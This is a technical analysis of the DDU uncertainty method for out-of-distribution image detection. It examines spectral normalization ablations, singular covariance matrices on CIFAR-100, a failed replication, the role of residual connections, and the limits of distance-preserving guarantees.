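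Most of DDU's published results don't separate the effect of SN from that of the density score. For ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, Mukhoti and colleagues compare DDU with the softmax entropy of ordinary networks, so the score and the training change together. They make the same comparison for residual networks trained on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set, softmax entropy gives an AUROC of 51.42%, barely above chance, and DDU gives 71.29%. It is unknown how much of this 20-point difference comes from SN, because the only ImageNet density score they report without SN is for a VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

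Other choices affect the density score more than SN does. Mukhoti and colleagues compared two ways of fitting Gaussians to existing features, using either one covariance matrix per class or one shared across classes. For CIFAR-10 networks, sharing the matrix lowered AUROC by more than eight points on both near sets, around 20 times the effect of SN, and raised it by about half a point on SVHN. For CIFAR-100 networks, it lowered AUROC by 14 points on Tiny-ImageNet and raised it by five points on SVHN.

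Training also matters among networks that have both residual connections and SN. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted class Gaussians to the features of a Wide-ResNet trained as an SNGP, which has a Gaussian-process output layer in place of softmax. For CIFAR-10, the density score reached 89.97% on CIFAR-100 and 90.30% on Tiny-ImageNet. Softmax-trained Wide-ResNets without SN scored slightly higher, at 90.94% and 90.62%. The SNGP networks had their own training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer, but it does show that combining residual connections with SN doesn't guarantee a better density score than an ordinary residual network has.

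### Whether the ablation changed only SN

Mukhoti and colleagues' ablation may have changed more than spectral normalization (SN). Its figures for Wide-ResNets without SN match those for the plain softmax baseline in the main results to the second decimal, including the ± values. The networks without SN are evidently the baseline networks, to whose features Mukhoti and colleagues then fitted Gaussians.

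This is a sensible way to save 25 training runs, but it leaves the baseline's architecture unclear. If the baseline uses the standard residual block, without DDU's average pooling and modified activation function, the networks with SN differ from it in three ways, and the effect attributed to SN in the ablation is the combined effect of all three.

In the introduction to their DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues say that the method needs "no changes to the model architecture beyond spectral normalisation", but in the method section they mention minor changes to the standard residual block. They do not say whether the softmax baseline includes these changes. The later software probly includes such changes in its DDU function, which applies spectral normalization, replaces the activation functions and inserts average pooling in a single step. Comparing a network before and after this step therefore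 measures the combined effect of all three changes.

Average pooling could improve detection without SN. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 halves the image's resolution twice, so a path through the standard shortcuts at both reductions uses only one position in 16. Average pooling gives every position some influence. Mukhoti and colleagues say this change "improves uncertainty quality without sacrificing accuracy", so they too would expect part of the gain to come from the pooling.

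The activation function could affect a Gaussian score even more directly, by making a previously useless feature informative. Suppose that, for images of trucks, the input to one activation averages −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual activation function turns nearly all these values into zero. It also turns an unfamiliar image's input of −4 into zero, so the feature doesn't help detect that image. DDU's function multiplies negative values by 0.01, which gives the trucks an average of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the unfamiliar image a value of −0.04. That is four standard deviations from the mean, which adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if the feature is uncorrelated with the others. A difference of 0.02 would barely change the classifier's output. The effect on the score would be weaker for features that average many image positions.

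Training Wide-ResNets with DDU's residual block but no SN would remove the doubt. Comparing them with the existing SN networks would isolate the effect of SN, and comparing them with the baseline would isolate the effect of the two changes to the block. If the baseline has the standard block, the published CIFAR-10 figures of +1.78, +0.40 and +0.45 measure the combined effect of all three changes, and the effect of SN alone could be smaller or larger.

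Steger and colleagues worked from DDU's public code, but they do not say whether their ResNet-18s without SN kept the modified block. If those networks kept it, the comparison changed only SN, which would be a simple explanation for why the Wide-ResNets gained 0.4 points on the near sets and the ResNet-18s gained almost nothing. The difference in architecture and the noise in five runs could also explain the gap.

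### Too few images per class

The CIFAR-100 results have a separate problem, because 500 training images per class are too few for each class's covariance matrix to be invertible. Once their mean is subtracted, 500 feature vectors span at most 499 dimensions. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, so each class's matrix has zero variance in at least 141 directions.

The usual remedy is to add a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the variance in every direction. If $a_i$ is an input's deviation from the class mean along the $i$-th principal direction, and only the first $r$ directions have positive variance $\lambda_i$, the squared distance becomes

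$$\sum_{i \le r} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i + \varepsilon} \;+\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_{i > r} a_i^2$$

The second sum covers the directions in which the class's training images do not vary, and $\varepsilon$ alone determines its weight. Suppose the deviations in these directions have a combined length of 0.01. They add 100 to the squared distance when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which may dominate the score, but only 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$, which has little effect. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can therefore change what the score measures.

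Mukhoti and colleagues compute the inverse and determinant by Cholesky decomposition, which requires positive variance in every direction. Their published algorithm contains no correction for singular matrices, although their CIFAR-100 results must depend on one. Singular matrices can also make a threshold set from the training images' densities unreliable. A class's training images have no deviation in the empty directions by construction, but new images of the same class almost always have some. If $\varepsilon$ is very small, the threshold may reject nearly every new image, familiar or not. The published comparisons would not reveal this problem because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

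Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with SN on growing portions of Dirty-MNIST and averaged the log density of the test images. The average was about −270 trillion with 1% of the data (about 120 images per class), about −79 trillion with 2%, and −1,279 with 10% (roughly 1,200 images per class). They interpret the rise as a sign that the density score captures uncertainty that more data can reduce. But much of the jump between 2% and 10% probably occurs because each class gains enough images to make the covariance matrix of ResNet-18's 512 features invertible.

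Singular matrices do not always produce such numbers. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, each class has 500 images for 512 features, so the covariance matrices are singular, but the average log density was only −1,715. A density score can also still detect unfamiliar inputs when the matrices are singular, though its quality depends on the correction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so on CIFAR-100 its class covariance matrices lack variance in at least 1,549 directions. DDU with this network still reached 82.11% on Tiny-ImageNet, about one point below the Wide-ResNet.

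A fixed $\varepsilon$ could affect the comparison between networks with and without SN, because rescaling all the features can then change the ranking of inputs. If SN halved every feature, it would divide the variances by four, and the same $\varepsilon$ would be four times as large relative to them. Batch normalization may keep the features' size roughly constant, but SN can also change how the variance is distributed among directions. The correction may therefore have had a different effect in the two groups of CIFAR-100 networks, and it could have suited one group's features better for reasons unrelated to preserving distances.

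This is a smaller concern for CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images for 640 features, enough to give positive variance in every direction unless some features are constant or redundant. The five-point gain is on CIFAR-100, where the correction matters most, and the gains on CIFAR-10 are all below two points. This suggests that the correction may explain part of the larger gain, but the SVHN result complicates that explanation. The CIFAR-100 networks used the same Gaussians for both OOD sets, so the correction must have lowered the score without SN on Tiny-ImageNet while leaving it about equal to the score with SN on SVHN. That is possible, because the two sets may differ from the training images in different directions, but nobody has shown it.

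### The CIFAR-100 result that did not replicate

In their main experiments, Steger and colleagues replicated DDU on Wide-ResNet-28-10s with SN, averaging ten runs per training set. The table compares their AUROCs with Mukhoti and colleagues' figures for the same architecture and dataset pairs.

| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax entropy: Mukhoti and colleagues | Softmax entropy: Steger and colleagues | Density: Mukhoti and colleagues | Density: Steger and colleagues |
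|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.05 | 93.46 | 97.86 | 98.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.02 | 89.71 | 91.34 | 89.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 89.07 | 89.25 | 91.07 | 89.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.37 | 84.00 | 87.53 | 70.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 82.57 | 82.78 | 83.13 | 54.14 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the density score fell from 83.13% to 54.14% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is close to guessing. On SVHN, it fell by almost 17 points. Steger and colleagues report standard deviations of about 2.5 points for these two results, so chance cannot explain the gaps.

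The two groups' classifiers were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-100, at 80.84% for Steger and colleagues' networks and 80.98% for Mukhoti and colleagues'. Their softmax entropy AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet differ by only 0.21 points, so a difference in how the groups prepared the OOD images is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap must come from the Gaussian fit, or from properties of the features that have little effect on softmax outputs.

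Steger and colleagues suggest that density scores do poorly on near OOD images because these may share features with the training images. This may well limit every density score, but it can't explain why the same method did so much better on the same images in the original experiments. It also doesn't explain the result on SVHN, since house numbers look nothing like most CIFAR-100 classes.

A difference in the covariance correction would explain much of the pattern. The two groups' density scores differ by at most 2.34 points on CIFAR-10, where the classes have enough images, but by 17 and 29 points on CIFAR-100, where they don't. Both groups use the same general method, and Steger and colleagues say they used the public DDU code, so a different correction would have to come from a later version of the code, another numerical precision or a detail of their own pipeline. Differences in training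 or in the residual blocks could also have contributed. Steger and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, while Mukhoti and colleagues trained their softmax baselines for 350. No published comparison separates these causes.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the replicated density scores are about two points lower on both near sets. That is still more than four times the gain that Mukhoti and colleagues measured from SN there, so whatever causes the gap matters more for near OOD detection with DDU than SN does. The replicated density scores are also slightly lower than the softmax entropy scores of the same networks, even though all of those networks had SN.

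The five-point gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore the largest effect in these comparisons but also the weakest evidence for SN. It comes from one experiment, which may also have changed the residual block and whose covariance matrices need an unreported correction. When others later replicated the result with SN, it was 29 points lower. Repeating the ablation with several values of $\varepsilon$, and choosing the best value for each group of networks using only familiar images, would show whether the gain remains. The SVHN gain for networks trained on CIFAR-10 is more credible, because the matrices there have enough data, the replicated density score is as high as the original, and the smaller ResNet-18 experiment points in the same direction.

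## What residual connections contribute

Mukhoti and colleagues suggested that residual connections, more than SN, might explain why their Wide-ResNets detect unfamiliar images well. Their evidence comes from training VGG-16, which has no residual connections, with and without SN, again averaging results over 25 runs.

### Spectral normalization in a VGG-16

The table gives the AUROC of the Gaussian density score as a percentage. The last column is the Wide-ResNet's AUROC minus the VGG-16's, in percentage points, with both networks lacking SN.

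| Trained on | OOD set | VGG-16 without SN | VGG-16 with SN | Change | Wide-ResNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.25 | 89.62 | +0.37 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.55 | 86.37 | −0.18 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 86.78 | 86.63 | −0.15 | 3.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.65 | 75.99 | +0.34 | 11.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 74.32 | 74.06 | −0.26 | 3.81 |

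SN made no detectable difference to the VGG-16s. Mukhoti and colleagues' ± values are very probably standard errors, in which case every change is within about one standard error of zero. The CIFAR-10 results are precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points on the two near sets, where the Wide-ResNets gained 0.40 and 0.45. For CIFAR-100 networks, the standard errors of the changes are 1.6 and 2.4 points, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

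On the three CIFAR-10 pairs, the effect of SN differs between the two architectures by 2.3 to 3.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The distance argument predicts such a difference, because a VGG-16 has no shortcut for SN to protect. If SN only helped training in general, it might be expected to help a VGG-16 somewhat too.

However, there are at least two other explanations. One is that the Wide-ResNets with SN may also have had DDU's average pooling in their shortcuts, while those without SN did not. If the pooling produced the gain, the VGG-16s would not have shown it, because they have no shortcuts. The other is that batch normalization may have limited the effect of SN in the VGG-16s. Many versions of VGG-16 for small images apply batch normalization directly after every convolution, which cancels any rescaling of the weights. In a Wide-ResNet block, the second convolution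 feeds directly into the addition, so SN can change the size of its output.

SN may have helped the VGG-16s' softmax entropy slightly. Its AUROC rose on all five pairs, by 0.16 to 1.78 points, but no single rise was much more than two standard errors from zero.

### How much of the gap is about density

The gap between the architectures is much larger than most effects of SN. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the Wide-ResNet's lead is roughly four to eleven times what SN adds to a Wide-ResNet. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet with CIFAR-100 training, where the doubtful five-point gain from SN exceeds the Wide-ResNet's 3.81-point lead.

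But residual connections are only one of many differences between the two networks. Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and produces 640 features, compared with 16 layers and 512 features for VGG-16, and it is far wider. It also classifies more accurately, scoring 95.98% on CIFAR-10 and 80.26% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.63% and 73.48% for VGG-16. A better classifier may have a better density score for reasons unrelated to residual connections.

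One rough correction is to take the Wide-ResNet's lead with the density score and subtract its lead with softmax entropy. Another is to subtract its lead when each architecture is used in an ensemble of five networks, scored by the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. None of the networks in the next table use spectral normalization.

| Trained on | OOD set | Lead in density | Lead in softmax entropy | Remainder | Lead as ensemble | Remainder |
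|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.83 | 8.68 | −1.85 | 4.93 | +1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 4.39 | 6.91 | −2.52 | 3.12 | +1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 3.84 | 5.35 | −1.51 | 2.40 | +1.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.89 | 0.69 | +11.20 | −0.08 | +11.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 3.81 | 5.10 | −1.29 | 4.29 | −0.48 |

In four of the five cases, the density gap is no larger than the softmax gap. Switching from softmax entropy to density helps a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 more than it helps a Wide-ResNet (by 3.49 points against 1.64 on SVHN, for example). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that VGG-16's features have collapsed too badly for a density score to use them.

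The subtraction is valid only if whatever improves softmax entropy improves the density score by the same number of points, and if residual connections don't improve softmax entropy themselves. If they do, the subtraction removes part of their effect on the density score. It also counts a point near 95% the same as a point near 85%, although a point near 95% is a much larger share of the remaining errors. Measured by the share of wrongly ordered pairs, the Wide-ResNet's advantage on SVHN is about the same for both scores, with 64% fewer errors for density and 61% fewer for softmax entropy.

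The choice of control matters even more. With ensembles as the control, the Wide-ResNet's remaining advantage is between one and two points on each CIFAR-10 pair. Mukhoti and colleagues make a similar comparison, pointing out that VGG-16's density score does not beat a VGG-16 ensemble, whereas a Wide-ResNet with SN beats its own ensemble in almost all cases. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from residual connections or with none.

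A large gap remains after both corrections only for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN. This is partly because the Wide-ResNet's softmax entropy scores unusually low there, at 77.42%. Ordinary versions of ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121 score between 81% and 86%, so the softmax lead of 0.69 probably understates how much better residual networks are in general. Using the networks with SN instead, where softmax entropy scores are more typical, reduces the remaining gap from 11.20 to 3.38.

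VGG-16 is also poorly suited to estimating a separate covariance matrix for each CIFAR-100 class. It has 512 features and only 500 training images per class, and the smallest estimated variances are least reliable when these two numbers are nearly equal. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the smallest positive estimate would be about 0.0002 for 512 features and about 0.02 for the Wide-ResNet's 640, based on random matrix theory. The score involves dividing by these estimates, so very small ones add noise. This may be why the ± value for Tiny-ImageNet is 1.73 for VGG-16 but only 0.08 for the Wide-ResNet. A ResNet-18 also has 512 features, so comparing it with VGG-16 would have been fairer on CIFAR-100.

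### Differences among networks that all have shortcuts

Density scores also perform differently across networks that all have residual connections, which gives another way to judge the gap. Steger and colleagues applied DDU to four such networks trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the AUROC ranged from 93.92% for ResNet-50 to 98.62% for Wide-ResNet-28-10, a spread of 4.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 86.92% for ResNet-101 to 89.03% for ResNet-18.

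So a ResNet-101 with both residual connections and SN scored barely higher on CIFAR-100 than Mukhoti and colleagues' VGG-16 with neither, which scored 86.55%. The comparison is a little unfair to the ResNet-101, because Steger and colleagues' density scores for Wide-ResNets on near OOD sets are about two points below Mukhoti and colleagues'. Even so, depth, width and the number of features can evidently change the score by a large fraction of the gap between VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet.

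DenseNet-121 offers a slightly different test. Its layers place their output alongside their input instead of adding the two together. If two inputs differ by $\delta$ and a layer's outputs differ by $\Delta$, the squared distance afterwards is

$$\|\delta\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

This is never smaller than $\|\delta\|^2$, so a layer cannot cancel its shortcut even without SN. Information can still disappear between blocks, where the network compresses its features. If cancellation is a serious problem in ordinary residual networks, DenseNet should have relatively good density scores.

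In Mukhoti and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, DDU performs better with DenseNet-121 than with ResNet-50, by 1.44 points on SVHN, 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on Tiny-ImageNet, even though DenseNet's softmax entropy is more than a point worse on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This pattern does not hold for networks trained on CIFAR-100. There, DenseNet's density score is 1.10 points better on SVHN but 0.26 worse on Tiny-ImageNet, while its softmax entropy is better on both. All these density scores come from networks with spectral normalization, so we cannot tell from them whether DenseNet needs it less.

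### Dirty-MNIST and the evidence for collapse

The most striking result in favour of DDU comes from an experiment on Dirty-MNIST, the mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, with Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as the OOD set. Mukhoti and colleagues compared VGG-16 and LeNet, a small early convolutional network, with a ResNet-18 that had SN. Steger and colleagues later repeated the experiment but scored it differently. All the scores in the table are density scores.

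| Network | Mixed digits against Fashion-MNIST (Mukhoti and colleagues) | Ambiguous digits against Fashion-MNIST (Steger and colleagues) | Clean digits against three OOD sets (Steger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 71.41 | 79.84 | 84.11 |
| VGG-11 | – | 97.84 | 97.42 |
| VGG-16 | 89.01 | 97.32 | 97.78 |
| ResNet-18 with SN | 99.91 | 99.89 | 99.78 |

Mukhoti and colleagues take the first column as evidence that density scores need both residual connections and SN. But they report no result for ResNet-18 without SN, so the near-perfect result could come from the residual connections alone, from SN, or from another property of ResNet-18. LeNet and VGG-16 both lack residual connections and SN, yet their scores differ by 17.6 points, so other aspects of the architecture matter.

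VGG-16 does much better in the rerun, and the difference in scoring cannot account for this. Half of the Dirty-MNIST test digits are clean and half are ambiguous, so the AUROC for the mixture is the average of the two separate results:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

If the AUROC is 97.32% for ambiguous digits, a mixed result of 89.01% would require only 80.70% for clean ones. Steger and colleagues measured 97.78% for clean digits against Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and kMNIST (Japanese characters) together. Even with perfect detection of the other two sets, the figure for Fashion-MNIST alone must be at least about 93%, which puts the mixed result at about 95% or higher. The VGG-16s in the rerun were therefore substantially better than the original, despite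 being trained for the same number of epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. Mukhoti and colleagues give no error bars for this experiment, so their VGG-16 may have scored low by chance.

They also argue that VGG-16 and LeNet suffer from feature collapse because the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. They acknowledge in their supplement that this does not necessarily follow, because images with the same density can have very different features. Under a single Gaussian centred on zero, for example, the features +2 and −2 have equal density. The densities can therefore overlap because the Gaussians describe the features badly, even if the features have not collapsed.

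The last-layer ensembles that Steger and colleagues designed for another purpose provide a more direct test. These ensembles are trained to disagree on extra images. When those images came from Fashion-MNIST's training set, the ensemble separated Fashion-MNIST from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 98.07% on LeNet's features and 99.68% on VGG-16's. Even LeNet's frozen features must therefore have kept most of the information needed to tell clothes from digits. LeNet's density score reached only 79.84%, mainly because it did not use this information.

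This ensemble had the advantage of learning from images of clothing, but it still reached 96.45% on LeNet's features when Steger and colleagues used Japanese characters as the extra images instead. At least on this dataset, residual connections seem to matter more for arranging the features so that class Gaussians can detect unfamiliar images than for keeping those images distinct.

Weak evidence suggests that depth hurts OOD detection in networks without residual connections. The deeper VGG-16 was worse than VGG-11, from the same family, at separating ambiguous digits from all four OOD sets that Steger and colleagues tested, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. This would be expected if each extra layer discards a little more information. However, VGG-16 was slightly better with clean digits.

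Mukhoti and colleagues also tested VGG-16's density score in active learning, which repeatedly uses a model to select the next images for a person to label. They started with 20 labelled digits and added the five images with the lowest density at each step until they had 300. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, so a good score had to be low for unfamiliar images but not for merely ambiguous ones. DDU with a ResNet-18 did far better than VGG-16's density score. But VGG-16 again lacked both residual connections and spectral normalization. With about 30 images per class at most, the covariance matrices for 512 features also depend heavily on the numerical correction.

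### ImageNet-O

The gap between residual networks and VGG-16 is also large on ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three architectures on it and used ImageNet-O as the OOD set. The table gives the figures from both the preprint and the CVPR version.

| Network | Softmax entropy, preprint | Density, preprint | Softmax entropy, CVPR | Density, CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.65 | 59.44 | 51.42 | 71.29 |
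| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.44 | 63.15 | 52.71 | 73.12 |
| VGG-16 | 50.51 | 51.73 | 50.67 | 54.32 |

Each network's accuracy is identical in both versions, so the networks are probably the same and something in the evaluation changed. The ranking did not change, but ResNet-50's lead over VGG-16 grew from 7.7 to 17.0 points.

Subtracting the softmax gap would leave almost all of this lead, because softmax entropy is close to chance for all three networks. But it would probably stay close to chance even for a much better classifier, so we can't use it to determine how much of the density gap comes from general classifier quality.

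It is also unclear whether the residual networks used SN. Mukhoti and colleagues label their density scores "DDU", which by definition includes SN, and describe VGG-16 as having neither SN nor residual connections. Their CIFAR results list separate accuracies for DDU and the softmax baseline because the two come from different networks. But their ImageNet results list only one accuracy for each architecture, which suggests that the same networks produced both scores. If so, ResNet-50's 20-point improvement over softmax entropy would come entirely from the change of score, not from SN.

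ResNet-50 also has more features than VGG-16, 2,048 compared with usually 512, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment suggests that a density score benefits from having many directions in which the training features hardly vary. Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes lowers ResNet-50's AUROC from 71.29% to 61.68%. That is still seven points above VGG-16 with a separate matrix for each class, so the residual networks' advantage does not depend entirely on how well each class's covariance can be estimated.

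### An experiment that would isolate residual connections

No published study appears to have removed the residual connections from an otherwise unchanged image classifier and then fitted a Gaussian to each class's features. The closest is probably the 2024 action-recognition study, which added residual connections to a graph network and got mixed results, but its data and architecture are very different from those of an image classifier.

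The experiment would not require much compute. A ResNet-18 is shallow enough that it should still train without its shortcuts, and removing them leaves its depth, width and 512 features unchanged. Training it with and without shortcuts, and with and without SN, would give four groups of networks. If the distance argument is right, SN should help only in the networks with shortcuts. If residual connections are enough by themselves, removing them should hurt detection with the density score more than detection with softmax entropy.

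Removing the shortcuts could also reduce accuracy, which would bring back one of the problems with VGG-16. Researchers could instead weaken the shortcuts gradually, by having each block compute $\alpha x + g(x)$ and lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0. If the density score became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs while accuracy was still stable, a worse classifier could not be the explanation. Training a linear layer to separate familiar from unfamiliar features at each value of $\alpha$ would then show whether the network had lost the difference or the Gaussians had stopped detecting it.

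## Whether the distance guarantee holds in the networks that were tested

The distance argument starts from a guarantee about a single residual block. Suppose the block's own layers, $g$, stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $a$, which is called the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If $a$ is below one, the output $f(x) = x + g(x)$ satisfies

$$(1-a)\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \;\le\; (1+a)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

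With $a = 0.5$, for example, every distance stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size. The networks in the ablations don't meet the guarantee's conditions. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the networks may still preserve distances, but only measurements can show whether SN helps them do so.

### How far one block can stretch

In a Wide-ResNet, $g$ contains two convolutions. If SN caps the spectral norm of each at 3, together they can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 9. The lower bound is then $1 - 9 = -8$, which has no effect because distances are never negative.

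Mukhoti and colleagues report this coefficient only for Dirty-MNIST, but they probably used a similar one for the CIFAR networks. The default for DDU in probly is 3, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the DDU paper, gives a typical range of 3 to 6 for DDU and related methods. No value in this range makes the bound useful, and with a coefficient of 6 the two convolutions could stretch a difference by a factor of 36.

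A cap below one would satisfy the condition but guarantee very little across a whole network. With both convolutions capped at 0.9, $a$ is at most 0.81, and each block keeps at least 0.19 of any distance. Even if all 12 blocks of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 met the condition, the guarantee would allow some distances to shrink to $0.19^{12}$, or about two billionths, of their original size while others grew by a factor of $1.81^{12}$, or more than a thousand.

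These figures leave out batch normalization, which has a Lipschitz constant of its own. After training, it multiplies channel $i$ by $\gamma_i/\sigma_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale and $\sigma_i$ is the channel's standard deviation, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these ratios in absolute value. A channel with $\gamma_i = 1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.1$ stretches differences tenfold. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports constants of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, with ratios above one in 95% of channels. If both batch normalizations in a block reached 12, the bound on $g$ would rise from 9 to $9 \times 12 \times 12 = 1{,}296$. This is a worst case, reached only if the directions that each layer stretches most line up.

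DUE, proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, corrects for this. Like SNGP, it combines a residual network with a Gaussian process, but it also applies SN to batch normalization by scaling down $\gamma$ when its Lipschitz constant is too large. Mukhoti and colleagues describe SN only on the convolutional weights, so the DDU networks apparently lack this correction. Smith and colleagues found networks difficult to train under a strict cap, with batch normalization's constant held below one, so they moved batch normalization out of the residual branches instead.

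The cap on the convolutions is also approximate. For convolutions larger than 1×1, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that can underestimate the largest singular value but never overestimates it. Suppose the true value is 4, the estimate is 3.5 and the cap is 3. SN multiplies the weights by 3/3.5, which leaves a true value of about 3.43, still above the cap. Mukhoti and colleagues take their approximation from the same source, and it affects nearly all of a Wide-ResNet's convolutions. This error is probably small compared with the effect of batch normalization.

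### Downsampling and the number of dimensions

The guarantee also assumes that the shortcut passes its input on unchanged. This is false where the network reduces the image's resolution, because even DDU's average pooling gives some different patches the same output. In probly's version of DDU, a 1×1 convolution follows the pooling. SN does not stop this convolution's smallest singular values from approaching zero, so the convolution can erase more information.

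A more basic obstacle is that the network reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 turns it into 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never sends two inputs to the same point, and a theorem Brouwer published in 1911 implies that no such map into fewer dimensions exists. Some different inputs must therefore have the same features, whatever the SN coefficient.

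Following their argument, one could look for such inputs by taking many small steps. At any image, at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions have no first-order effect on the features, so a small step of length $\epsilon$ in one of them changes the features by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$. One hundred steps of 0.01 cover a total length of 1 and change the features by roughly 0.01, while ten thousand steps of 0.0001 cover the same length and change them by roughly 0.0001. If the steps don't double back, the image moves a long way while its features hardly change.

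Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues' analysis to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to bi-Lipschitz features. The analysis supports a weaker claim about coarse image structure, but its first theorem rules out bi-Lipschitz features in networks like the ones Mukhoti and colleagues used.

One reply is that a network need not keep all inputs apart. Most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like noise, and photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the data lie on a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all inputs, and that distance on it reflects meaningful differences. The distance between two sentences, for example, would reflect how similar their meanings are rather than how many words they share.

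On this view, a good feature map reduces the number of dimensions without merging familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fewer dimensions help because the usual similarity measures can't adapt to the structure of the data, so a Gaussian process applied directly to high-dimensional inputs tends to generalise poorly. Whitney proved that any smooth surface of $k$ dimensions fits into $2k$ dimensions without crossing itself, so 640 features are enough to keep images distinct when they vary in up to 320 independent ways.

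This reply shows that a suitable network could exist, but not that SN produces one. SN limits stretching equally in every direction and does not identify the directions in which photographs vary. The surface would also have to include unfamiliar images, which are absent from the training data. The bound for a residual block concerns ordinary distance between inputs, which van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves call "less meaningful" for images. For example, moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe changes nearly every pixel, even though the content is almost the same.

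### Which distortions affect the density score

Invertible linear changes to the features don't affect AUROC, so even a large distortion of distances may not matter for DDU. The proof takes a few lines. Let $z' = Az + b$ for every feature vector, with $A$ invertible. The fitted mean and covariance of class $y$ become $A\mu_y + b$ and $A\Sigma_y A^\top$, so the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

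$$(z-\mu_y)^\top A^\top \left(A\Sigma_y A^\top\right)^{-1} A\,(z-\mu_y) = (z-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y)$$

The log-determinant grows by $2\log|\det A|$ for every class, and the class frequencies stay the same. Each class's density is therefore divided by the same number, and so is their sum:

$$q'(z') = \frac{q(z)}{|\det A|}$$

Uniform stretching or shrinking therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain a gain from SN. SN can change the ranking only by affecting distortions that vary across the space or remove a direction completely.

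The distance guarantee is a poor match for the Gaussian density score. A network can violate any reasonable lower bound without affecting detection. Even a network that keeps every distance between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value can distort distances unevenly enough to change how the score ranks inputs.

Adding $\varepsilon$ to every variance breaks the exact invariance. After the change of features, the corrected matrix is

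$$A\Sigma_y A^\top + \varepsilon I = A\left(\Sigma_y + \varepsilon\,(A^\top A)^{-1}\right)A^\top$$

This is equivalent to keeping the old features and changing the correction so that it is larger in the directions that $A$ shrinks. The library Fortuna, whose DDU module is adapted from Mukhoti and colleagues' code, lists possible corrections in increasing order, from zero through $10^{-10}$ to 0.1. This order suggests that the program tries them in turn until the calculation succeeds. If the original experiments worked this way, networks with and without SN may have received different corrections, which matters mainly for CIFAR-100.

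### A weaker guarantee for coarse image structure

Smith and colleagues try to replace the full guarantee with one that can still hold after downsampling. An image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Downsampling by a factor of four preserves roughly the lowest quarter of the frequency range if the network first filters out the rest. The patches (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) differ only at a high frequency, which is why average pooling gives them the same output. If residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences, those differences will remain after downsampling.

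Their theorem applies to a block whose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below one. It also requires the difference between two inputs to be "low-frequency dominant" when it reaches an activation function, meaning that the low band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. The block should then preserve at least a fraction $1 - L$ of the low-frequency distance. Convolutions act on each frequency separately, so SN directly limits their effect on the low band. ReLU, the usual activation function, mixes frequencies by replacing negative values with zero. The dominance condition is meant to stop this mixing from increasing the low-frequency difference.

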